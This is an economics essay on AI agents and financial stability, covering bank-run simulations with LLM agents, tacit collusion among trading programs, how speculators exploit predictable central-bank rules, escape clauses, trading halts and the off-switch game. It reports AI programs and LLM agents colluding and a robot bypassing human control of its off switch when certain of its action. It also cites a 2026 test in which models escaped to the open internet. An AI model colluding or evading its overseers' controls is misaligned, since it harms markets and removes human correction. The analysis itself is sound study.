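In a bank run, the agents can cause a collapse without any false information. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors, all played by the same language model. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor stays or withdraws. The bank pays from its cash first and then has to sell assets at a discount, so each withdrawal leaves less for the others. A second game has eight lenders who decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a company. In both games, nobody loses anything if everyone stays.

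Fu and colleagues ran each game 35 times, five with each of seven models. The bank failed in 27 runs and the company in 29. The researchers then tried three arrangements that let agents commit to staying.

| Failures in 35 runs | Bank | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 27 | 29 |
| Bank or company pays agents to commit | 16 | 17 |
| Bank or company asks for unpaid commitments | 10 | 13 |
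| Agents form their own coalition | 9 | 15 |

Payments worked least well because the promised money added to the debts of an already fragile bank. Fu and colleagues rank coalitions first for bank runs, partly on a broader measure of welfare, but coalitions had only one fewer failure than unpaid agreements. The finding that early commitment helps is more reliable. When agents had committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of simulations succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. Part of this difference arises because committed money cannot be withdrawn. But depositors outside the coalition also became calmer. Their reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20 percent, while without any arrangement it rose towards 53 percent.

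The high failure rates are weaker evidence about real banks. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was possible, and the simulated depositors have no deposit insurance. Each agent also reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator draws its action at random from that probability. If all 15 depositors report 5 percent, nobody would withdraw if each simply took the action it thought more likely. With random draws, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one withdraws in that round, and the rest then see a weaker bank.

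Results differed greatly between models. DeepSeek's model never lost the bank, even with no arrangement, while four others lost it every time. But in the lending game, DeepSeek's model failed in all five runs. This is evidence against the idea that capable models all behave alike, and it suggests that a mixture of models might behave quite differently from the uniform groups in these tests.

### Agents that learn and agents that reason

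How an agent makes decisions may matter more than who built it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. Thirty of a fund's 50 investors decide whether to take their money out early. Leaving pays 1. If W investors leave, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. The 1.25 reflects the fund's losses when it has to sell assets in a hurry.

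At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do, so it makes sense to do whatever the others do. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 if nobody leaves and about 1.05 if the other 29 do, so nobody has a reason to leave. Everybody should leave when θ is below 0.5.

Both kinds of agent behaved correctly at the extremes. Anand and colleagues then made the payoff risky, so that θ became the probability of receiving the full return, and agents otherwise received nothing. The average payoff was unchanged. The language models behaved as before, but the Q-learning programs began to leave en masse even when the economy was strong.

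They do this because of how they learn. Suppose a program estimates the payoff from staying at 1.6 and moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Five defaults in a row reduce it to about 0.94, below the safe payoff of 1. The program then leaves every time, except in random experiments that become rarer as training goes on, so it has few chances to learn that staying is usually better. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Once enough programs have made this mistake, staying really is less rewarding for the others. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the programs' coordination leaves all of them worse off, unlike the collusion other researchers have found among pricing algorithms.

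The language models had trouble only in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others do. Thirty copies of the same model, given the same instructions and information, made different predictions about what the others would do and split between leaving and staying. Their decisions became more consistent when each copy received a slightly different private signal about the economy.

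The Q-learning result is a reason for caution about automated stabilization, because the highest-scoring interest-rate controller in Wang and colleagues' simulations also used Q-learning. A controller that once cut rates just before an unrelated surge in inflation might stop cutting them in slumps. But the study behind the Q-learning result used only one simple learning method and one language model, and better exploration during training would probably weaken the effect.

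### Do AI agents herd less than people?

There is some evidence that AI agents herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information and herded less than people had, although they could be led to herd when told to maximize profit. Rajan wonders whether AI could stay calm and keep buying while people panic. The language models in Anand and colleagues' fund, which calmly ignored default risk, offer some support for this.

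However, herding means copying other people's trades, and agents can make the same mistake without copying anyone. The funds that used portfolio insurance in 1987 did not need to watch one another to trade alike, because they had bought the same rule. Two trading agents built on one model could likewise misread the same announcement in the same second, even if each acted independently. Experiments on herding do not test for this, so their results barely change the estimated risk from agents that share a model.

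The investor Paul Kedrosky, speaking in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), described running language models through seven lightly disguised financial crises. The models tended to be too calm about real crises, expecting them to work themselves out, and to overreact to trivial events. Kedrosky also described a simulation in which adaptive AI traders synchronized the market and set off a series of crises when they made up only about 6 percent of it, or even less. Such a low threshold is possible in principle, since it was 10 percent in the portfolio insurance example and would have been 5 percent if sales had moved prices twice as much. But Kedrosky described the simulation only briefly, and Ross and colleagues saw pricing errors fall steadily as language models' share of their market grew.

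In a lighthearted test of similarity, Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. ChatGPT barely changed it, while Claude and Gemini produced quite different verses. Three poems are weak evidence, but Rajan infers from the variety that differences in design and training would weaken coordination between AI traders and make them harder to predict.

The simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions trigger or prevent it. They cannot show how likely a crash is, because their markets have only one asset or one bank, firms do not form borrowing chains, and no agent goes bankrupt and is replaced by a better one. Determining how alike AI traders are would require trading records. Even records as detailed as those from the E-mini would not show which model placed an order, and Ross and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring firms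 to disclose it.

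## What happens when traders can predict the controller

A central bank has to be predictable if it wants people to believe its promises. But predictability also makes it easier for traders to bet against the bank, or to provoke it into a response they can profit from. This conflict is most severe when the bank has promised to defend a price, and human traders exploited such promises long before AI agents existed.

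### Sterling in 1992

Britain joined Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, which committed it to keeping the pound above a floor of about 2.78 German marks. By September 1992 the pound was almost at the floor. Suppose a trader borrowed £100 million and sold it for DM278 million. If the floor held, the pound might recover by 1 percent, and the trader would lose about £1 million buying it back. If Britain abandoned the floor and the pound fell to DM2.50, the marks would buy £111 million, a gain of £11 million. So the bet was worth making for anyone who saw more than an 8 percent chance of devaluation. Traders call this a one-way bet, because the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain.

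On 16 September the government raised the Bank of England's interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further increase to 15. This hardly affected the bet. Borrowing £100 million for a week at 15 percent costs less than £0.3 million, which raises the break-even chance of devaluation from 8 to about 11 percent. But Britain was just coming out of a long recession and most homeowners had variable-rate mortgages, so traders could see that the government would not keep interest rates that high for long. They went on selling, and Britain left the mechanism that evening. The pound fell to about DM2.50 within weeks, and George Soros's fund made about $1 billion.

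The traders had correctly predicted that the Bank would keep its promise to buy pounds at the floor, but only temporarily. Software that could not abandon the floor might have given Britain more credibility, which would have helped. But borrowers would have borne the cost, and the Bank would still have needed enough foreign currency to keep buying pounds.

### Hong Kong's double play in 1998

Hong Kong's peg was more credible than Britain's, and in 1998 speculators tried to profit from the HKMA keeping its promise. The currency board's automatic interest-rate response had worked in October 1997, when heavy selling of Hong Kong dollars briefly drove the overnight rate to almost 300 percent. At that rate, borrowing HK$30 billion costs about HK$250 million a day, and the sellers soon retreated. But according to the South China Morning Post, share prices fell 29 percent that month.

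HKMA's *Monetary Stability*, a review of 1998, describes how speculators positioned themselves to exploit the "predictable nature" of the interest-rate response. Joseph Yam, who ran the HKMA, explained this "double play" in a speech, *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability* (1998). Hedge funds borrowed about HK$30 billion while interest rates were relatively stable, so a later spike would cost them little. They also sold an estimated 80,000 share-index futures contracts, which would earn them HK$4 billion for every 1,000 points the Hang Seng Index fell. When they sold the borrowed Hong Kong dollars, the currency board would raise interest rates and share prices would drop.

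Holding the borrowed money cost about HK$4 million a day, and a fall of 100 points in the index would have covered that cost for 100 days. In mid-August the index was at about 6,650. Norman Chan, who commanded the defence, recalls in HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019) that officials thought the speculators were aiming for 4,000. A fall that large would have earned them about HK$10.6 billion. If the peg had broken, they would also have profited on the currency they had sold.

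The HKMA first tried to keep the selling from pushing up interest rates. In early August it bought more than HK$30 billion from sellers, paying with the government's foreign-currency savings, which the government was drawing on anyway to cover a budget deficit. These purchases left the monetary base largely unchanged, and interest rates rose only slightly. But the selling continued, and rumours spread that the peg would break over a long weekend.

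On Friday 14 August, Chan met the heads of Hong Kong's three largest stockbrokers, asked them to switch off their phones, and told them to open trading accounts for the HKMA, which had never bought shares directly. The index rose 8.5 percent that day. Over ten trading days the government spent HK$118 billion, about 18 percent of the assets of its Exchange Fund, on the 33 shares in the index, according to the HKMA's companion article. On the last day, 28 August, turnover reached a record HK$79 billion, with the HKMA almost the only buyer, and the index closed at 7,830. Anyone who had sold 80,000 contracts at 6,650 had lost about HK$4.7 billion, though funds that had sold earlier at higher prices did better.

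Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, thought the purchase unwise, and Yam reported that Milton Friedman thought officials had gone crazy. In *Why We Intervened* (1998), a newspaper article published during the operation, Yam had argued that the aim was to show currency manipulators that they might lose money, not to prop up share prices. In his October speech, he added that officials had no view on the right level of the market. Greenspan doubted that anyone could reliably tell manipulation from sharp but legitimate trading. This is a serious difficulty, and a controller programmed to intervene only against manipulators would still face it.

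It is also hard to say how much the purchase achieved. *Destructive Ambiguity*, from the critic David Webb's site, notes that the index fell 7.1 percent the day after the buying stopped. Losses after Russia's default on 17 August led banks to cut lending to hedge funds, which then had to close positions across Asia. The officials who ran the operation give it much of the credit. At a minimum, the purchase kept the speculators from collecting the profit they expected at the end of August, and the peg survived.

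In September the HKMA repaired the rule itself by explicitly promising to exchange banks' Hong Kong dollar balances at 7.75 per US dollar and letting banks borrow more freely against the HKMA's own debt securities. *Hard Lessons and Radical Reforms* puts the Aggregate Balance at only US$250 million during the attack, about one-fifteenth of the speculators' HK$30 billion. By the end of the year the liquidity buffer, including what banks could borrow, was around US$7 billion, more than enough to absorb a sale of that size without extreme interest rates.

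The repaired rule was, if anything, more predictable than the old one, but selling currency no longer moved interest rates so sharply. The double play had depended on a response that was both large and predictable. Yam acknowledged that the repair required the HKMA to accept larger swings in its foreign reserves, and he doubted that the new rule alone would have stopped the August attack.

### When a central bank dare not tighten

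Investors can also influence a central bank without attacking a peg. Under financial dominance, a central bank forgoes a necessary interest-rate increase, or cuts its rate, because it fears a financial crisis.

Suppose inflation is two points above target and the central bank's loss is the squared inflation gap plus half the squared output gap. Leaving the interest rate alone gives a loss of 4. Raising it by two points brings inflation back to target and lowers output by 1 percent, for a loss of 0.5, so the central bank should raise it. But if investors have borrowed so much that the increase would bankrupt many of them and lower output by 3 percent, raising the rate gives a loss of 4.5, and the central bank does better by tolerating the inflation.

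A fund with $100 of bonds of duration five loses about $10 when interest rates rise by two points. It survives if it has $15 of its own money and fails if it has only $8. No single fund can deter the central bank from raising rates, but each can earn more by borrowing more, and together the funds may become too fragile for the central bank to tighten. This fragility also reinforces itself. Brunnermeier argues that a predictable central bank lowers measured risk, which encourages investors to borrow more and makes the system more fragile. He recommends regulation that keeps the financial system sturdy, because investors can deter tightening only if it would really cause serious financial damage.

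Authorities have rescued markets under pressure, as they did in 2008 and again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, but it is much harder to show that investors have ever made themselves fragile on purpose. A central bank with a second instrument can sometimes support markets without giving up its interest rate policy. The Fed raised its interest rate less than two weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, while lending to banks separately. However, generous emergency lending gives investors another reason to take risks.

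### Asymmetric understanding

In a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier asks how this contest would change if AI agents did much of the trading. His central concept is asymmetric understanding, in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond in the situations that matter, while the other's best model of the first side is systematically wrong. This differs from ordinary asymmetric information, where one trader may know a fact that another does not, but both could discuss it in the same terms.

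Brunnermeier defines understanding as having a model detailed enough that adding correct detail would not change its answer to the question at hand. Doctors used aspirin successfully for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation did not change their prescriptions. They could rely on experience because aspirin does not adapt to the people studying it. A trading agent may change its behaviour as soon as the central bank changes its policy, so a record of past trades can be a poor guide to its future trades.

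He illustrates the asymmetry with the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be a strong one. A central bank might similarly fail to recognize a trap, such as a set of positions that forces it to lend, until it was too late to avoid it.

AI agents are likely to learn a central bank's reaction function, because its speeches, minutes and past decisions are public and developers can train models on them. The agents are harder to understand, because people cannot translate their parameters into reasons, and new instructions or retraining can change their behaviour. The market as a whole is harder still to understand, because many such agents respond to one another. Brunnermeier expects this asymmetry to persist even if the central bank has its own AI. That seems plausible, since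 a public institution, unlike a trading firm, has to explain its decisions.

But a trader needs to predict more than the central bank. The Hong Kong speculators also had to predict that other people would sell shares when interest rates rose, as they had in October 1997. Brunnermeier himself notes that two AI traders may be unable to understand each other, so an agent in a market full of inscrutable agents would share much of the central bank's difficulty. The asymmetry would be most dangerous if one agent were far ahead of the others, or if many could coordinate.

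### Brunnermeier's advice to central banks

Brunnermeier wants central banks to prepare for this possibility with strict, blunt rules. Suppose a central bank promises emergency lending whenever an average of twenty stress indicators passes a threshold. A fund that needs a loan could push up the few indicators that depend on thinly traded markets. An AI-run rule might use thousands of inputs and adjust in real time, which would give traders more to exploit and leave the public unable to check it. A single capital requirement for every kind of asset is harder to manipulate, but it penalizes safe and risky investments alike, and Brunnermeier calls this a retreat.

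Going back to discretion would not solve the problem if officials behaved consistently. Central banks have often practised "constructive ambiguity", leaving it unclear whether they would rescue a troubled bank so that nobody could count on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to infer the pattern from past decisions. Traders could then exploit it as an unwritten rule, but the public could not hold officials to it.

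The double play is a difficult case for his advice, because a currency board is about as strict and blunt as a monetary rule can be, and its simplicity let speculators calculate their profit in advance. Blunt rules probably work better as limits on what traders may do, such as capital requirements, than as central bank commitments to respond to trades in a fixed way.

Where some ambiguity is useful, Brunnermeier recommends genuine randomization within announced bounds. A public rule might set the range of possible actions, and the central bank would then pick one at random. An agent could not predict the choice, however much data it had.

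Randomness will not deter an attack that is still profitable on average, though. Take a fund with 80,000 short contracts and a budget of HK$400 million for borrowing costs. Suppose it gains HK$4 billion if the automatic response lowers the index by 1,000 points, and loses HK$4 billion if officials buy shares and raise it by 1,000. Officials would have to buy at least 45 percent of the time to remove the fund's expected profit. If they bought one time in ten, the fund could expect to make HK$2.8 billion after borrowing costs. A currency peg requires a fixed price, so officials could randomize only how they defend it. A little randomness in interest rates may do little economic harm, but officials would have to tell borrowers that part of their mortgage rate had been set at random.

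Brunnermeier also suggests that a central bank could act directly instead of relying on traders to adjust longer-term rates. It could trade long-term bonds itself, direct credit to particular borrowers, or pay interest on a digital currency held by the public. Central banks in countries with thin bond markets already use direct tools such as credit ceilings. Even an unused tool could weaken the traders' bargaining position, as an unannounced power to buy shares did in Hong Kong. But direct intervention gives officials more influence over who gets credit and, as Brunnermeier concedes, committing the central bank's balance sheet can invite the attacks it is meant to prevent.

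In his paper, he also raises the possibility of separate press conferences for people and machines, though he expects this to help only partly. Reuters reporter Ann Saphir found central bankers at the symposium more concerned with near-term problems. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said papers that "frame stark alternatives" could help the discussion.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

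Traders could more easily set a trap for the controller if their programs could coordinate without being instructed to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning programs could do this in a simulated market (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*).

In the basic version, two speculators know the true value of an asset before they trade. They trade alongside noise traders and "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. A market maker sees the total orders from speculators and noise traders but cannot separate them. It sets the price using past data. The asset then pays its true value and expires, and a new asset replaces it in the next period. Both speculators use Q-learning, and each sees only the previous price, the previous value and the current value. They cannot communicate, and each is rewarded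 with its own profit.

A simplified market shows what speculators could gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, and each unit they order raises its price by $1.

| | A's order | B's order | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

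Both programs earn more if they both keep their orders small, but each can earn even more by ordering more while the other holds back. In markets with little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned to deter this. After a price moved unusually far towards the asset's true value, both traded aggressively for a while and then went back to smaller orders. In the table, placing the larger order earns an extra $2.25 once, but each later period of competition costs $2, so two such periods make it unprofitable.

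When random trading was heavy, the programs could not infer each other's behaviour from the price, yet they still earned more than competition would allow. As in the hot stove effect, unlucky losses led the programs to avoid large orders. Lucky gains did not have the opposite effect, because the programs repeated the large orders until the average result became clear. But because the programs all made the same mistake, it raised their profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices revealed less about the asset's true value, and trading moved prices more.

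The columnist Aaron Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word and may matter in court, but the behaviour distorts prices just as much whatever it is called. Research discussed in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) raises a more important objection. It attributes such results to too little exploration during training and concludes that regulators need worry only about unsophisticated algorithms. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), pricing programs that use deep reinforcement learning settle closer to competitive prices, and economists still dispute whether simpler ones really learn to punish each other.

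More advanced systems are not necessarily safe, since other experiments have found collusion among LLM agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that sellers' agents in simulated auctions were more inclined to collude when they could communicate, and that this inclination varied between models.

Brunnermeier goes well beyond the simulation when he cites it as evidence that "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which traders drive up a price and then sell to latecomers, could go undetected. The simulated speculators profited by trading too little on correct information. Each asset expired at its true value after one period, so nobody could inflate its price and sell it later. The market also had no central bank for traders to trap. To make coordination harder in real markets, Brunnermeier suggests holding auctions at random times and publishing less detailed data,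 so that programs can't easily detect and punish a rival quickly.

### Rajan's replies

Raghuram Rajan, who discussed the paper at Jackson Hole, doubted that the contest would set humans against AI and thought both sides might be people working with AI. If he is right, the central bank would be less helpless, but better tools would not give it access to traders' private plans, and its own policy would still be public.

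Rajan also asked whether people are any less prone than AI to pursue the wrong goals or to act for reasons nobody can explain. Events in Hong Kong in the summer of 1998, which involved no AI, give this doubt some support. Hedge funds had hidden behind investment banks. Officials could see index futures positions building while share trading dried up, but Chan writes that it was not entirely clear to them what was going on.

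Regulators can already restrain traders they do not understand. Rajan lists capital, collateral and margin requirements, and limits on size and borrowing. An exchange can cap the number of contracts a fund may sell without knowing why the fund wants to sell them. Such limits can fail if a fund spreads its position over many brokers, or if many separate agents act the same way, so they work best when regulators can see who ultimately holds each position.

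Rajan's point that varied AI traders coordinate less well also applies to collusion. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings, and say this helped collusion, though they do not think it was essential. They also suggest that firms might settle on similar basic algorithms, because a better one would start a race that wiped out everybody's profits. That argument is rather weak, since any one firm would still be tempted to move first. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites evidence that LLM agents collude less when they differ, which supports Rajan. But variety also makes the market's overall response harder for a central bank to predict, so it only partly answers Brunnermeier's concern.

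Human traders have attacked pegs and exploited an automatic response, and authorities have repeatedly rescued fragile institutions. In simulations, programs have learned to limit competition. Nobody has documented an AI agent trapping a central bank. Brunnermeier presents his paper as a speculative study of an adverse scenario and says AI's benefits probably outweigh the downsides. Rajan concluded that changing policy requires more experience and debate. His caution is most persuasive for random interest rates and direct control of credit, which would do harm if the threat never appeared. Limits on borrowing would have been useful in 1998, as would checking whether an automatic response would move another market that traders can bet on. The usefulness of these two measures does not depend on any forecast about AI.

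## Human override: trading halts, off switches and escape clauses

A central bank that automates its policy can keep a human override for times when the controller works badly. But if officials can set a rule aside whenever they like, the public has little reason to expect the bank to follow it. Officials may also stop a controller that was right.

### Breaking a rule at a cost

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that a commitment which officials can break at a cost does better than either a rigid rule or full discretion. The model of inflation bias gives the same result once it includes a severe shock. Suppose that in one year out of ten, after people have agreed on wages, a crisis lowers output by 10 percent. The central bank's loss is

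L = π² + 0.5(π − πᵉ − s − 2)²,

where s is 10 in a crisis and 0 otherwise. As before, the central bank would like output to be 2 percent above its sustainable level. If officials are free to choose, their best inflation rate is (πᵉ + s + 2)/3.

| | Expected inflation | Loss in a normal year | Loss in a crisis | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 2 | 72 | 9 |
| Full discretion | 1.5 | 4.08 | 60.75 | 9.75 |
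| Zero inflation except in a crisis | 0.41 | 2.91 | 51.37 | 7.76 |

The rigid rule keeps expected inflation at zero but does nothing in a crisis. Discretion helps in a crisis, but it leads people to expect 1.5 percent inflation on average, which makes every normal year worse. With the escape clause, officials create 4.1 percent inflation in a crisis and none otherwise, so expectations rise only slightly.

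An escape clause works only if officials want to use it in a crisis and at no other time. Breaking the rule lowers the loss by about 26 in a crisis and by about 1 in a normal year. If officials face a penalty of 5 for breaking it, such as lost reputation, they will do so only in a crisis. Even if the whole country bears that penalty, the average loss rises only to 8.26.

An escape clause can do more harm than good if the penalty for using it is too low. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If people expect officials to break the rule only in crises, the benefit of breaking it in a normal year is less than the penalty. But if people expect officials to break it every year, expected inflation is 1.5 percent and the benefit in a normal year rises to 2, so officials do break it every year. The average loss is then larger than under the rigid rule.

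Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found the same trap in a model of fixed exchange rates. In one example, the best escape clause produced a loss of 1.90, compared with 2.16 for a permanently fixed rate. But the same clause could produce a loss of 2.65 if people expected frequent devaluations. In the model above, any cost between about 2 and 24 avoids the trap, because crises and normal years are so different. But real shocks come in all sizes, and Obstfeld doubts that anyone knows an economy well enough to set the cost accurately.

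Officials who can switch off an algorithm at will have full discretion, whatever its code says, while software with no off switch binds them to a rigid rule. The law can allow overrides but discourage them by requiring a public explanation or a large majority. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, note that work following Lohmann defines a central bank's independence as the cost of overriding it. In Britain, the Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy only in extreme economic circumstances, and its order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

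Lohmann's result relies on a human reaction that software lacks. In the model, the government rarely needs to override the central banker, who expects to be overruled in a severe shock and gives way first. A program has no career to protect, so either its designers must foresee the crisis and write the exception into the formula, or people must use the override. An automated central bank might therefore need more overrides than a human one under the same law.

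How much freedom a decision-maker should have also depends on what it knows that the public doesn't. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) study a central bank with private information about the economy and find that the best arrangement is a simple cap on inflation, with a free choice below it.

Suppose the best inflation rate is 0, 1, 2 or 3 percent with equal probability, and only the central bank knows which. The bank is biased and always chooses a rate one point too high, so its squared error is always 1. Fixing inflation at 1.5 percent is worse, with an average squared error of 1.25. Letting the bank choose any rate up to a cap of 2.5 percent lowers the average to 0.625, because the bank can still use its knowledge when inflation should be low. But if the bias is two points, the best cap is 1.5 percent. The bank would always want to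 exceed that cap, so inflation would always be 1.5 percent.

By the same reasoning, officials' power to override a program is most useful when they know things the program doesn't, such as what a failing bank told them that morning. If they only see the statistics the program has already used, an override mostly adds their own bias.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the other problem, that the person with the switch may be wrong. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but has incomplete information about what that is. The human knows whether the action is good but cannot write down all her preferences.

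Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A perfectly informed human allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. The robot's actions are bad 40 percent of the time, so here the override helps as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot. If 90 percent of the robot's actions are good, deferring stops being worthwhile once e exceeds 0.1. As controllers improve, the human has to be more accurate for the override to help.

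That changes when mistakes are much larger than gains. Suppose an action gains 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 50 in the remaining case. Acting at once is worth 0.49 on average, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 0.99 − 1.49e. The human can be wrong up to about a third of the time and still be useful, even though the robot is wrong only once in a hundred. This is a good argument for keeping an override on a controller that has an excellent record but could do enormous damage.

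The game assumes that switching off is harmless, but an interest rate has no neutral off position. If officials freeze the rate while inflation is rising, the real rate falls and stimulates the economy further. Suppose switching off has a payoff of −5 instead of 0 in the first example. Deferring is then worth 4 − 11e, so letting the robot act is better if the human is wrong more than 18 percent of the time. With a payoff of −10, the override never helps.

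The value of deferring to a human also depends on which mistakes the human makes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. A tired reviewer might allow every good action and nine out of ten bad ones. In the original example, this reviewer would be wrong only 36 percent of the time, but every error would let a bad action through. Deferring to the reviewer would be worth 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, barely more than acting at once, and a small loss from delay would wipe out the difference.

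A human overseer may also make the same errors as the machine. In 1970 an official checking a Taylor rule would probably have approved its mistakes, because the official would have believed the same estimates of potential output. The off-switch game models uncertainty about what people want, and it assumes that the human knows. Central bankers know more than a program about which outcomes they would accept, but often no more about what the economy will do. They could more easily notice that a fixed unemployment target had become absurd than correct an error in the estimated output gap.

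Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a robot does better by bypassing human control of its off switch when it is certain of its action's value but not of the human's judgment. That can be sensible, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't let the toddler switch it off. But a controller that is wrongly certain of its objective has the same incentive. Brunnermeier suggests designing financial AI to treat its stated objective as incomplete evidence of what regulators want, which gives it a reason to accept correction.

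Giving the controller an incentive to defer to a human is not enough if the human errs too often, and training may remove that incentive. The override should therefore work without the controller's cooperation. Brunnermeier cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw to reach the open internet, even though the test was meant to block direct access. An exchange that can reject a trading program's orders can block its trades even if the program ignores a command to stop.

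### Trading halts in the United States

US exchanges halt trading across the whole market when it falls 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day. They also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price gets stuck at the edge of a band around its recent average. The investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* puts the edges 5, 10 or 20 percent from that average for most shares, depending on their price and category.

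Trading halts are human overrides only indirectly, because people chose the thresholds years before and software stops the trading. Brunnermeier credits halts with giving traders time to work out what is going on and slower investors a chance to buy.

According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, the first market-wide trading halt was on 27 October 1997, and it was the only one before 2020. There were then four within ten days in 2020, which exchanges and trading firms reviewed in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

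| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt, Eastern time | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, prices steadied and became more informative after trading resumed, and selling pressure eased.

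Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and calmer trading afterwards does not prove that the halts caused it. The index ended three of the four days below the level that had triggered the halt. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was real bad news and a halt shouldn't stop prices from reflecting it. But it does make their success hard to measure, since nobody can observe how the same mornings would have gone without a halt.

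According to MIT Sloan, the economist Hui Chen asked whether trading needed to be paused so often during a market shock. Chen and co-authors modeled a market with and without circuit breakers and found that circuit breakers generally lower share prices. A plausible reason is that investors pay less for a share if they might be unable to sell it when they most need to.

The events of March 2020 also exposed a mismatch between two safeguards, the overnight limit on futures prices and the market-wide trading halt, although each worked as designed. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen to the 5 percent limit and could fall no further, so investors could not tell from the futures price how low shares might open. The futures exchange later raised the limit to 7 percent and arranged for futures to resume trading five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt.

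Trading pauses in single shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, fewer than 500 shares and exchange-traded funds had almost 1,300 pauses between them. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its shares because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That trade becomes risky when the fund or some of its shares stop trading, and some funds fell much further that day than the shares they held.

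Market-wide halts also do not apply outside regular trading hours, according to Optiver's *5 things you should know about*. A program that trades overnight therefore does so without them.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A trading halt can also cause the panic it is meant to stop. In the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold for a halt.

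Suppose a share has fallen from 100 to 94, and trading will halt if it reaches 93. An investor who must sell by tomorrow can sell now for 94 or wait, expecting to get 94.50 if there is no halt and 91 after one. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above about 14 percent. But selling makes a halt more likely, which may lead other investors to sell too.

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5 percent in the early afternoon, and the loss reached 7 percent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the loss went from 5 to 7 percent within about two minutes of the pause ending, and the market closed after less than 15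 minutes of trading in total. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

The two thresholds were too close together. After a 5 percent fall, traders knew that a further drop of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. In the United States, the market has to fall another 6 percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, and 7 more to close for the day. China's 5 percent threshold was also low for such a volatile market.

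Investors also had other reasons to sell. Chinese manufacturing data were weak, the currency was falling, and investors expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to end. The CSI 300 lost roughly another tenth by the end of January, without a circuit breaker. The speed of the fall after each pause suggests a magnet effect, but the later losses suggest that many investors wanted to sell anyway.

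The American evidence is more reassuring. WFE found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts in March 2020, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. This could be because the thresholds were further apart, or because the first halt lasted only 15 minutes and investors expected to trade again, but it is hard to tell from so few halts.

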